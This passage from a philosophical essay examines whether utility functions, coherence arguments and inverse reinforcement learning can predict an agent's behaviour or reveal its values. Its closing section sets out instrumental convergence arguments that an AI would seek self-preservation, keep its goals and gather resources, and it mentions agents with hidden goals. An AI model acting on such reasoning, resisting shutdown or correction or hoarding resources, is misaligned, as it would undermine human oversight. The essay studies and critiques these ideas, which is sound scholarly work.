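2. *Transitivity.* If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. *Independence.* If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers some chance of X to the same chance of Y, when it would otherwise get the same third thing in both cases.
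4. *Continuity.* If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to having Y for certain, and prefers Y for certain to some other gamble between X and Z.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can assign numbers to the outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value. The agent need not calculate anything or have heard of utility. Dreier (1996) points out in *Rational preference* that this makes "maximise your expected utility" strange advice, because anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms is already doing so, and anyone whose preferences break one has no utility function to maximise.

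Such a function can predict choices that nobody has asked the agent about. The holidaymaker's utilities are 1 for Cardiff, 0.75 for Bangkok and 0 for Amsterdam. If we offer her either a 50% chance of Bangkok or a 40% chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, the expected utilities are 0.375 and 0.4, so she should take the chance of Cardiff. For ten destinations, ten numbers cover all 45 pairs and infinitely many lotteries. The forecast could be wrong, so it has some content. But it assumes that "a holiday in Bangkok" is the same outcome every time we offer it.

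### A utility function for a twitching robot

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has shown how little is left if we drop that assumption. Let the outcomes be whole histories, each containing everything the agent sees and does from beginning to end. If *h\** is the history that the agent in fact produces, we can define

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h = h^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

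The agent gets 1, the most it could have got, so it has maximised its utility. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also points out that any behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that behaviour highest.

A robot could have its motors wired to a random number generator, so that it twitches left or right once a second. Over three seconds, it has eight possible histories. If it goes left, right, left, we can fit a utility function by assigning 1 to that history and 0 to the other seven. If it had gone right three times, we would have assigned the 1 to that history instead. If it breaks down in the fourth second, we can assign the 1 to the history that includes the breakdown, so that breaking down at that moment also maximises its utility.

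This doesn't help us predict the fourth twitch. Left and right are both consistent with the first three, and a utility function fits each. We can't tell which function is correct until the robot has moved.

Shah's own version assigns 1 to whatever action the agent would take after each possible history, and 0 to every other action. That function yields predictions, but to write it down we would already have to know what the agent would do in every situation.

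The twitching robot maximises expected utility without pursuing any goal. Shah used it to argue against people who had reasoned that a superintelligent system would look like a maximiser of expected utility, and would therefore pursue some goal and resist anyone who got in its way.

### The fruit-swapper

The axioms seem to have more force when we imagine someone breaking one. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, describes an agent who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, a penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a penny to swap the carrot for an apple. A man who starts with an apple and £10 would have an apple and £9.97 after these three swaps. If his preferences stay the same, a trader can repeat the cycle 333 times in all, leaving him with an apple and one penny. Philosophers call this a money pump and often use it to argue that preferences ought to be transitive.

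However, we can make the cycle disappear by adding dates to the fruit. Perhaps the man likes having a banana in the first period, a carrot in the second and an apple in the third. Suppose each of these is worth 2p to him, and any other fruit in any period is worth nothing:

| What he does | Value of fruit | Fees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the apple throughout | 2p | 0p | 2p |
| Swaps once and keeps the banana | 2p | 1p | 1p |
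| Swaps twice and keeps the carrot | 4p | 2p | 2p |
| Goes all the way round | 6p | 3p | 3p |

On this description he has done as well as he could.

Descriptions like this aren't always a trick. Someone who buys a ticket for a circular boat trip gets off where she got on, with less money, but nobody has exploited her. She enjoys the ride, so we might expect her to buy a ticket for a similar trip next summer. But we can't use the dated fruit to predict what the man will do in the fourth period, because we would have to make up more numbers, and we could choose any we liked.

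### Maurice's holidays

The philosopher John Broome asked how much redescription we should allow. In his example, a traveller called Maurice chooses staying at home over going to Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying at home.

This looks like another cycle, but Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reports an explanation that Maurice could give. If he stayed at home when he could have gone mountaineering, he would look like a coward. Staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is a different outcome, and he ranks the two at opposite ends of his list:

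1. Home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, having turned down mountaineering

There is no cycle here, and we can represent his preferences with the numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0.

Broome's essay "Can a Humean be moderate?", reprinted in *Ethics out of Economics* (1999), discusses moderate Humeans, who agree with Hume that no preference is irrational by itself but still require a person's preferences to be consistent. If we can always split one outcome into two, no pattern of choices is inconsistent, so their only requirement doesn't rule anything out.

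To avoid this, Broome thinks we need a rule about which differences matter. We could count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could count any difference, but require people to be indifferent between two outcomes unless the difference makes it rational to prefer one. Under both rules, some preferences are irrational in themselves, which a Humean can't accept. Broome concludes that moderate Humeans must either allow any pattern of choices or stop being Humeans.

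Dreier tries to save the moderate position by asking Maurice whether he really cares about what he has turned down. If Maurice didn't notice that his choices went in a circle, or noticed and didn't care, his preferences are irrational. But he might sincerely rank staying at home after turning down Rome above going mountaineering. Nobody could offer him that choice, because if mountaineering were on offer, staying at home would mean turning it down. Dreier thinks this preference is enough to make Maurice's choices rational.

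Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But she gets homesick if she goes to Italy when she could have stayed at home. Her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's, yet she fails Dreier's test, because the distinction she cares about is between two ways of going to Rome. Dreier could extend the test to all such distinctions, but then people would have to consider a great many choices they will never face.

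Dreier's question is still a good one for predicting what Maurice will do. An observer needs to know which differences Maurice actually responds to, not a rule about which ones he ought to respond to, so a Humean can use this method without conceding anything. If Maurice is afraid of looking like a coward, he should be happy to stay at home when nobody will find out that he could have gone mountaineering. If he still chooses the mountains, his explanation is probably wrong. Mauricette should go skiing whether anyone finds out or not.

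Amartya Sen made a related complaint about tests of internal consistency, which compare a person's choices with one another without asking what the person is trying to do. He imagines a guest whose host offers her two desserts and will eat the one she leaves. She takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the big one. Her choices form a cycle, which looks inconsistent until we know that she is being polite. Once we know that, we can guess that she would take the big apple if the host said he couldn't stand apples.

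### Will capable agents become utility maximisers?

Some writers on AI have argued that sufficiently capable agents will come to act like maximisers of expected utility. Thornley traces the claim to a 2007 paper by Stephen Omohundro, and Yudkowsky developed it further. The argument is that agents that break the axioms of expected utility theory are open to money pumps, which are series of trades that leave them with fewer resources. Losing resources makes an agent worse at getting whatever it wants, so efforts to make agents more capable should remove this weakness.

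Bales breaks the argument into parts and thinks each part fails. First, nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Someone who violates that axiom might pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of some terrible outcome, and the same amount to avoid a 1% or 0.01% chance. These payments may be unwise, but they aren't a guaranteed loss, because each one does reduce the risk.

A capable agent might also remain vulnerable to money pumps because fixing the problem isn't worth the trouble. Many company boards still decide by majority vote in a highly competitive world, although this can produce cyclical preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

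Fraudsters usually lie to their victims instead of looking for cycles in their preferences, so perfectly consistent preferences would give an agent limited protection, and its designers might do better to teach it about the stock market. Bales concludes that we shouldn't expect complete immunity from money pumps. He thinks the argument may still support the weaker claim that capable agents will be pushed some way towards maximising expected utility, especially when other agents are likely to exploit them.

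His last objection matters most for prediction. Even if a capable agent did act as if it were maximising expected utility, we could not predict anything about its behaviour from that fact, because the same is true of every agent.

Thornley argues that people have misunderstood the theorems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows which preferences a utility function can represent. It does not concern exploitation, and a money-pump argument needs further assumptions to show that agents will have such preferences. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states the disputed claim more precisely and argues that it is false in general.

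Thornley concentrates on the completeness axiom. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. But she might still have no preference between the album and the egg plus a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and it violates completeness.

A trader could try to exploit the gap by offering her the album for the egg, and then the egg minus a dollar for the album. She has no preference between the items in either swap, so she could accept both and end up a dollar worse off. But her preferences don't force her to accept, and she can avoid the loss by never choosing anything she considers worse than something she has already turned down. Under this policy, once she has given up the egg, she refuses the second swap because the egg minus a dollar is worse than the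 egg. Thornley shows that the policy never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what trades are coming and she can think ahead.

Thornley and Shah can both be right, even though Thornley says that this woman has no utility function and Shah can construct one for anybody. Thornley treats the egg as the same outcome whether or not she has turned down an album to get it. If we distinguish between outcomes by what she has turned down, as Maurice does, we can fit a utility function to her choices too. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works for his purpose, which is modelling behaviour, but notes that Thornley is asking whether an AI system would actually decide by maximising expected utility.

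The woman with the gap is also fairly predictable without a utility function. We can't say whether she will end up with the egg or the album, but if she follows her policy, she won't end up with the egg minus a dollar.

Shah's argument also has critics. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues that there is still some pressure on agents to become goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says he misses an important connection between satisfying the axioms and having goals. Defenders of the original argument also point out that engineers often reward AI systems for their results. Going round in circles gets worse results, so training should discourage it.

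That seems right for many systems, and Shah himself expects people to build AI systems with goals. But this is a prediction about how people will train them, and it doesn't follow from the four axioms, which the twitching robot also satisfies.

### Why should an anti-realist be systematic?

Joe Carlsmith asks why moral anti-realists should want their values to be systematic. Moral philosophers look for general principles that fit their judgements about particular cases, and they often give up judgements that don't fit. A realist can compare this to drawing a map, but an anti-realist thinks there is no territory to map. Carlsmith imagines an anti-realist who instead does whatever seems reasonable in each case as it comes. Her policy would fit her intuitions perfectly, since it would be a list of them.

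Even so, she couldn't act on wants that contradict each other outright. Suppose she wants to blame people who let a nearby child drown, not to blame people who buy expensive suits, and to blame either both groups or neither. She can't do all three, however little she cares about consistency. But someone can act on a cycle of preferences, as the fruit-swapper does.

Carlsmith is not convinced that money pumps give an agent a good enough reason to get rid of her cyclic preferences. In real life, people rarely lose money this way, and someone who wanted more money or power might do better to practise public speaking. To break a cycle, she would also have to give up a preference she actually has. If that preference concerns something she cares about deeply, saving a few pence may not be worth it.

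Cyclic preferences make an agent harder to predict when she meets a new choice. Adapting an example of Carlsmith's, suppose she prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. We offer her two lotteries. One gives her an apple or a pear with equal probability, and the other gives her an orange or grapes with equal probability. The first looks better because she prefers apples to oranges and pears to grapes. But the second also looks better because she prefers grapes to apples and oranges to pears. Someone who knew all four preferences still couldn't tell which lottery she would take.

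If an agent decides each case as it comes, her policy may have no compact description. Carlsmith doesn't think this is much of an objection, since the purpose of ethics isn't to predict oneself, and she can always ask herself what she thinks about a case. But it matters a great deal to an observer, who can't look inside her head. Suppose twenty charities ask her for different amounts of money. There are 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible patterns of yes and no. If she has a fixed limit and agrees to every request below it, only 21 of these patterns are possible. An observer who sees her agree to give £40 and refuse to give £50 can predict her answer to every request outside that range. If there were no connection between her answers, the first nineteen wouldn't help him predict the twentieth.

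People who decide case by case are probably rarely like that. Their intuitions come from the same upbringing and temperament each time, so a friend may be able to guess what they'll do even if neither could state a rule.

### Restrictions that give a utility function content

For a utility function to predict anything, we need to fix what counts as the same outcome before we see what the agent does. If an apple counts as the same outcome on any date, no utility function fits the fruit-swapper, and we have learned something about him. An observer can add a distinction later if she discovers that someone is polite or afraid of looking like a coward, but she should check whether it helps her predict new choices.

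The function also has to be reasonably stable over time, because numbers fitted to Monday's choices can't predict Tuesday's if they might all have changed overnight. Regular changes don't prevent prediction, so Parfit's man, who treats Tuesdays differently from other days, is still predictable. The agent that tosses a coin before every choice fails this test.

Even with fixed outcomes, many utility functions fit the same past choices but predict different future ones. A woman who has agreed to every request under £40 might have a limit of £45, or one that rises from £45 to £1,000 when the person asking is called Nigel. Unless we have seen how she responds to someone called Nigel, our only reason to prefer the first description is that it is simpler.

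Bales suggests that we should expect capable agents to have fairly simple utility functions, because these may be easier to compute with and successful agents may have a general bias towards simplicity. There is also a physical limit on complexity. An agent that makes one of ten possible observations every second could have any of 10<sup>80</sup> histories after eighty seconds, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, and it couldn't store a separate value for each. But simplicity doesn't guarantee that we can predict an agent, because the twitching robot is a very simple machine.

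We have to restrict the agent's beliefs as well. If a man walks into heavy rain without an umbrella, he may want to get wet, or he may want to stay dry and think the rain is about to stop. If we can give him any beliefs we like, nothing he does will count against either explanation. We usually assume people's beliefs roughly follow the evidence they have.

These are all assumptions about what the agent is like, and they can be false. None concerns whether its goals are worth having. If we make them about the surveyor, "he wants blue buttons" implies that he will probably pass over the green ones next Saturday, and we would have to reconsider if he came home with a bag of thimbles. Without these assumptions, the claim that he wants blue buttons is equally consistent with his staying in bed.

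## Can an agent's values be worked out from what it has done?

The donor who might give £1,000 to anybody called Nigel is one case of a general problem. Suppose we watch a man choose an apple over a pear ten times. Both "he likes apples" and "he likes apples until next Tuesday, and pears after that" fit all ten choices. The two descriptions predict different choices for the day after that Tuesday, and nothing he has done so far favours either.

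Bayes' rule shows how little the ten choices help. Call the descriptions *A* (apples) and *T* (apples until Tuesday), and call the ten choices *D*. Then

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(T \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid T)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(T)}$$

Both descriptions make the ten choices equally likely, so the middle fraction is 1 and the odds stay where they started. If these are the only two possibilities, an observer who began at 99 to 1 in favour of *A* gives a 99% probability to an apple on that Wednesday, and one who began at even odds gives it 50%. A thousand more apples before Tuesday wouldn't change either forecast. An apple on Wednesday would rule out *T*, but not a description like "apples until next month".

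The best argument that arbitrary values make agents unpredictable is probably that, if any values are possible, some set of values fits both what an agent has done and whatever we might predict it will do next. Objective moral facts could have ruled out the odd sets, but moral anti-realism denies that there are any such facts, so it seems to leave nothing that could.

But predictions about emeralds have the same problem. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out in the 1950s that the emeralds examined so far fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are green if examined before a certain future date, and otherwise blue". Nobody concludes from this that predicting the colour of emeralds requires facts about what colour they ought to be. Any forecast from past observations needs a prior, so we need to know where a sensible prior about values could come from.

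### Are there things nobody could want?

Some philosophers have denied that people can want just anything. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagines someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. If he says that he has no purpose for it and sees nothing good about it, but just wants it, Anscombe thinks we no longer understand him. We would understand if he said that the mud symbolized something, or that he liked the feel of it. Gosling's *Desirability Characterisations* examines her claim that a series of questions like "Why do you want that?" has to end with an answer that presents the thing as desirable, after which there is no point in asking again.

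*On Desiring the Desirable* quotes two conditions from Anscombe for wanting something. The person must see the thing as good in some way, and that good must "really be one of the many forms of good", although he may be wrong that the thing has it. For example, a man could want mud because he mistakenly thinks it will cure his rheumatism, since health really is a good.

To forecast what someone will do, an interpreter could use a list of what people generally pursue, like Dennett's, just as well as the facts about what is good that the second condition seems to require. We could also predict that someone would fetch more mud without settling whether he really wanted it, as with Quinn's man who turns on radios.

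Suppose a stranger who speaks an unknown language picks up a green button and says a word. The word may mean "green", or it may mean "blue" and the stranger has misjudged the colour. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Donald Davidson argues that an interpreter can't start with detailed knowledge of a speaker's beliefs, so she has to work out his beliefs and the meanings of his words together. He compares this to decision theory, where choices depend on both beliefs and wants. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter assumes that the speaker is largely rational and that most of his beliefs are true. This constraint applies to the whole pattern of the speaker's attitudes.

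McGinn (1986) objects in *Radical interpretation and epistemology* that if interpretation had to be charitable, the sceptical worry that we might be wrong about the whole external world couldn't arise, and it plainly does. This counts against treating charity as a guarantee that people are mostly right, but not against using it to guess what a stranger means.

In *Radical interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) gives the interpreter much more information. She knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his whole physical history and what causes what inside him, and has to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. One of Lewis's principles for doing so is that Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of what he does. Another is a version of charity, on which Karl believes and wants what we would if we had lived his life, assuming that he shares our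 basic values and our way of learning from experience. On this principle, we shouldn't expect Karl to switch to pears on a Tuesday for no reason, because we wouldn't do so ourselves.

### Facts about value, or assumptions about people?

A moral realist might find this encouraging. If we can only understand people by assuming that they mostly want good things, then perhaps we can't describe human beings without relying on facts about what is good.

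But Lewis's principle uses the interpreter's own values. A Martian interpreter whose species hates being warm would assume that Karl hates it too, and she'd be surprised when he lit the stove. She could correct her mistaken belief that Karl is like her by watching human beings, without asking whether warmth is good. So charity about desires works as an assumption about Karl, which evidence can support or undermine.

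Davidson thought interpreters had to be charitable because, in his view, a creature whose beliefs were mostly false and unconnected wouldn't have beliefs at all. Even if he was right, this is a requirement for having beliefs and desires, and it doesn't determine which desires are correct. The coherent Caligula easily meets it, and an interpreter would have little trouble discovering what he wants.

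These principles also don't always lead to a single answer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the lesson of this tradition is that no way of settling what someone means and believes is ever uniquely correct.

### Rewards that fit any behaviour

Computer scientists ran into the same problem when they tried to automate interpretation. Reinforcement learning produces behaviour from a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards, looking for a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour.

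Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that many different reward functions will usually explain the same behaviour. A trivial example is a function that gives zero reward for everything. Every possible action is then equally good, so whatever the agent does is optimal (*Learning from humans*, The Gradient).

Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function that makes the observed behaviour look better than the alternatives by the largest possible margin. For the man with the fruit, this rules out complete indifference but not "apples until Tuesday", which makes his ten choices look just as good as "apples" does.

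Most researchers now use some version of the noisy choice rule, under which an agent that is indifferent between two options picks at random. The chance that such an agent would take ten apples in a row is 1 in 1,024, so ten such choices are strong evidence against indifference. But this inference depends on the rule's assumption about how wants lead to choices, since an indifferent agent could also take apples out of habit.

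### The man who wants pears and always gets it wrong

People forget things, put things off and misjudge in regular ways, so their mistakes aren't just random. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what we can infer about what someone wants if we don't know how rational he is. They describe a person as a reward function *R*, which is what he wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behaviour. His policy, meaning what he would do in every possible situation, is *p(R)*.

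To make things easy, they let the observer know the entire policy. If the man's policy is always to take the apple, at least three accounts of him fit:

| | What he wants | How he chooses | What he takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Apples | Takes what he wants most | Apple |
| Anti-rational | Pears | Takes what he wants least | Apple |
| Indifferent | Neither | Takes apples whatever he wants | Apple |

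In fact, any reward function fits any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy anyway. The anti-rational case works by a double negative. If *−p* is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R)$$

The natural response is to prefer the simplest account, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help. Their argument goes roughly like this:

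1. Measure the complexity of a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.
2. If a planner and a reward function fit the man, we can get his policy by applying one to the other, which takes only a short extra instruction. So no pair that fits him can be much simpler than his policy.
3. We can also build silly pairs from his policy with a few short instructions. For example, reward him for doing whatever he does, as in Shah's construction, and give him a planner that grabs the biggest immediate reward. So the silly pairs are about as simple as any pair can be.
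4. Turning a sensible pair into its exact opposite takes only two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple.
5. A sensible account of a real person contains a lot of extra detail about how he goes wrong. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for things. A full account would have to specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. So the sensible account is probably more complex than the silly ones.

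Steps 2 to 4 assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the sensible account has a one-character name. Step 5 is a conjecture. Step 4 seems enough to prevent an observer from working out someone's values by relying on simplicity, because the observer can't distinguish what the person wants from what he wants to avoid.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is, and they call the extra assumptions we need "normative". The label could mislead, because the assumptions are about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, not which wants are right. We often agree about what other people want, so we evidently do make such assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share priors that go beyond simplicity.

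The result also leaves the observer able to predict everything the man will do, because the argument assumes she knows his whole policy. All three accounts imply that he will take an apple on Wednesday. They differ on whether to give him pears for his birthday, and on what would happen if a therapist changed the way he makes decisions.

"Apples until Tuesday" is a different policy, and simplicity does count against it. Under the usual way of turning a program's length into a probability, each extra binary digit halves the prior. If adding the switch to pears takes seven digits, the odds against it are 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128, to 1. So simplicity might get the observer close to 99 to 1 on what he'll eat, even though she can't use it to work out whether he likes it.

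### Alice's poker hand

In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, kings over tens. She can lose only if Bob has both remaining tens, which is unlikely, though he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, from the odds, that she has the better hand, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and believe, from his confidence, that he has the tens. The desires are opposite, but each comes with a belief about Bob's cards that makes calling sensible.

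We could find out which it is by letting Alice see Bob's cards. If he doesn't have the tens, she will still call if she wants the money, but fold if she wants Bob to win. Watching someone in more varied situations often lets us tell explanations like these apart, but it wouldn't help with the rational man and the anti-rational one, since they behave identically in every situation.

### What behaviour does tell an observer

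If we assume we know how an agent chooses, we can say exactly what its behaviour reveals about its values. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works this out for several kinds of agent, assuming the observer has unlimited data.

An agent that always picks the best option reveals which option it prefers, but not by how much. An agent that follows the noisy choice rule reveals more, because it makes more mistakes when the options are close in value. If a man takes the apple over the pear 73% of the time, the gap in value between them is about 1/β. If he takes it 95% of the time, the gap is about 3/β. An observer can therefore learn more from an agent that makes mistakes than from one that doesn't, but only if the mistakes follow the rule, and as Skalse and colleagues say, people's mistakes rarely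 do.

Even then, some of an agent's values can stay hidden. Suppose the surveyor's trip to the market always ends back at home, and he doesn't prefer to have rewards sooner. If he now gets 4 extra points whenever he arrives at the bus stop and loses 4 whenever he leaves it, every possible trip has the same total as before, so he will behave in the same way. We therefore can't tell from his behaviour whether he values reaching the bus stop for its own sake and minds leaving it, or only wants to get to the market. We can still forecast where he'll go without knowing this, as long as the bus route stays the same.

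*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar limit for a wider range of problems, and shows that the reward can vary freely in situations the agent never reaches. Likewise, watching the man only this week leaves open what he will choose after next Tuesday.

Other recent work shows that what we can learn about an agent's values depends on what we assume about how it chooses. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning how to get what it wants. If we assume only that its choices become nearly as good as the best available over time, we can learn its favourite action in each situation but, in general, nothing more. If we assume that it follows the noisy choice rule, we can limit the error in our estimate of its reward function, by an amount that depends on how often it visits each situation. *Inverse Reinforcement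 Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that for any behaviour that gives every action some chance, we can find a reward function that fits it under the usual noisy choice rule, so the one we find need not be the agent's own.

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, argues that researchers can infer what people want from their choices only if they make assumptions about people's options, what they know and how noisy their choices are. If a researcher leaves out something that affects those choices, the inferred reward function will wrongly include its effect. For example, a man who never takes the train may live a long way from a station. A model that left out the distance would represent him as disliking trains, and would wrongly predict that he'd ignore a new station at the end of his road.

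### When the circumstances change

A woman uses a drinks machine every morning that gives tea or coffee with equal probability. She might value each drink at 5, or she might value tea at 10 and coffee at 0. Her average is 5 either way, so we can't tell from her visits which values she holds. If the machine is changed to give only coffee, she will keep using it in the first case and stop in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that a reward function learned in one environment may be essentially unconstrained in another where actions have different effects. Their result requires that rewards can depend on an action's outcome, as they do in this example.

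It would help to see her in a café, where she can order tea. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that if an agent follows a version of the noisy choice rule, observing it in sufficiently different environments can reveal its whole reward function except for a constant. We may not need the whole function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a 2022 proof that varied enough environments allow what we learn to transfer to new ones even if we can't fully recover the reward.

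Knowing what an agent wants may still not be enough. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that wants patients to recover and has learned exactly how well two treatments work on the patients it has seen. Some new patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. The authors give two models of how the disease works. Both fit everything the AI has seen, but they imply different recovery rates for the new patients:

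| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, first model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, second model | 80% | 40% |

The AI will choose B for the new patients if it has learned the first model and A if it has learned the second, and nobody can tell which from its past choices. We know its goal, and most people would call it good, but we can't predict its choice because we don't know enough about its beliefs.

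Bellot and colleagues also show that an observer can sometimes rule out an option, especially if the new condition was already common among the cases the agent learned from. But the agent's past behaviour rules out nothing if the agent learns only that something has changed, and not how, or if it has a hidden goal that might be completely unrelated to the one we measured.

### Where the prior comes from

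In practice, an observer usually has more evidence than ten choices. She knows that the apple-eater is human, and that human tastes in fruit come from tongues, noses and habits, which don't depend on the date. She may also have followed a thousand people who chose apples ten times in a row, and found that 990 of them were still choosing apples two weeks later. That gives her the odds of 99 to 1 without her having to decide whether apples are worth wanting.

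People sometimes change what they eat on a particular day, but usually something causes the change, such as a new diet. Suppose the man says he is giving up apples for pears on Tuesday. If people say this sort of thing 500 times as often when it is true as when it isn't, his statement moves the odds from 99 to 1 against a switch to about 5 to 1 in favour. The observer relies on charity to understand what he says, and on what she knows about people's honesty to decide how much weight to give it.

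Knowing about natural selection lets her form expectations about creatures she has never met. Heylighen notes that a thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water, because selection eliminated the ones that didn't keep themselves alive. So she can be confident, before seeing an unfamiliar mammal drink, that it will want water. Upbringing helps her tell members of the same species apart, as the button tin does with the surveyor. With an AI system, she can ask what text it was trained on and what its makers rewarded, and form some expectations before it has made any choices.

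These causes make some hypotheses about an agent much more probable than others, though they don't justify the values they produce. To use them, we have to assume that tongues and habits will work next week as they do now, and a determined sceptic can question that, just as she can question our predictions about emeralds. The causes also don't clearly distinguish the rational apple-eater from the anti-rational one, because natural selection acts on what animals do and the two do the same things. We might look inside the man's head to see how he decides, but as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, we would then need to know what the signals in his brain stand for.

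### Turtles, and agents with no relatives

Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is normally the sea. For millions of years, going to the light and going to the sea took them to the same place. Selection favoured both equally, so we can't work out from the turtles' history which they follow. On a beach with a brightly lit promenade, many crawl inland. Someone could have predicted this by putting a lamp behind a few hatchlings beforehand, but only if she had thought to test artificial light.

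The values of a new kind of agent are even harder to work out. In a 1983 postscript to his paper, Lewis admitted that he had posed the problem of Karl too individualistically, since there are others of Karl's kind. Much of what we assume about any one person comes from knowing other people. If Karl were the only one of his kind, with no known ancestors or makers, an interpreter would not have a thousand apple-eaters to compare him with, and her own tastes might mislead her as badly as the Martian's did. She could treat all goals as equally probable, but that would also be a prior, and nothing she knew about Karl would support it.

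## What can be predicted about an agent whose values are unknown?

If a stranger gets on a bus, we may have no idea where he is going, but we expect him to mind if the driver throws him off. Staying on the bus is useful for reaching almost any stop. Perhaps we could make similar guesses about an agent with no relatives and no known makers, even if we knew nothing about its final goals.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental goals. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) recounts that Omohundro argued in 2008, from microeconomic theory, that any efficient goal-directed system would have certain sub-goals, whatever its main goal and without anyone programming them in. He called them "basic drives", meaning tendencies that a system will have unless somebody deliberately counteracts them. Bostrom accepts the idea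 but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Most people file their tax returns because not filing causes trouble that gets in the way of other things they want, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to file.

### What is useful for almost any goal

Survival is the most obvious item on Bostrom's list. An agent whose goal concerns the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists. A machine that counts sand would therefore have a reason to avoid destruction even if it placed no value on its own existence.

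The agent would also have a reason to keep its final goal, because it is more likely to count sand tomorrow if it still wants to. Bostrom thinks keeping the goal is in a sense more basic than survival. A program that can copy itself needn't mind losing one copy if another carries on with the same goal.

Better thinking and better technology help an agent find good plans and carry them out, but only up to a point. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

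Resources such as matter and energy are useful because an agent with advanced technology could turn them into almost anything. Even an agent with a modest goal can have a use for extra resources. Bostrom imagines one that wants to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to keep checking that there really are 32. If there is a one in a thousand chance that it has miscounted, and each check catches nine errors out of ten, the chance of an uncaught error falls to one in ten thousand after one check and one in a hundred thousand after two, but never reaches zero. The agent will go on checking as long as doing so has no relevant downside and nothing else has a higher expected utility. An agent that can't easily gather resources, or whose rivals have already taken them, may not keep checking.

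### When an agent would change its goals

Bostrom allows several exceptions to the claim about keeping final goals:

- *Trust.* An agent may miss out on good deals if nobody trusts it to keep its side of the bargain. If others can inspect its goals, it may benefit from making promise-keeping one of its final goals.
- *Other agents' wishes.* Others may care what goals the agent has, and it may want to please or frustrate them.
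- *Goals about goals.* An agent might want to become compassionate, for example.
- *Storage.* If part of its utility function takes up a lot of memory and will almost never affect a decision, it may be better off deleting that part.

People also change their goals knowingly. Someone deciding to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake, although she doesn't particularly like children now.

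Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, go further and deny that instrumental rationality ever requires an agent to preserve its goals. They accept that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it. But they distinguish taking suitable means to one's ends from choosing one's ends for good reasons, and instrumental convergence relies only on the requirement to take suitable means.

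In one example, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. She abandons this goal on Monday night, and on Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. The argument is that she never failed to take a required means to a goal she had, because nobody offered her cake on Monday and she no longer had the goal on Tuesday. This fits the view, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, that someone who isn't taking the necessary means to an end can correct this by giving up the end.

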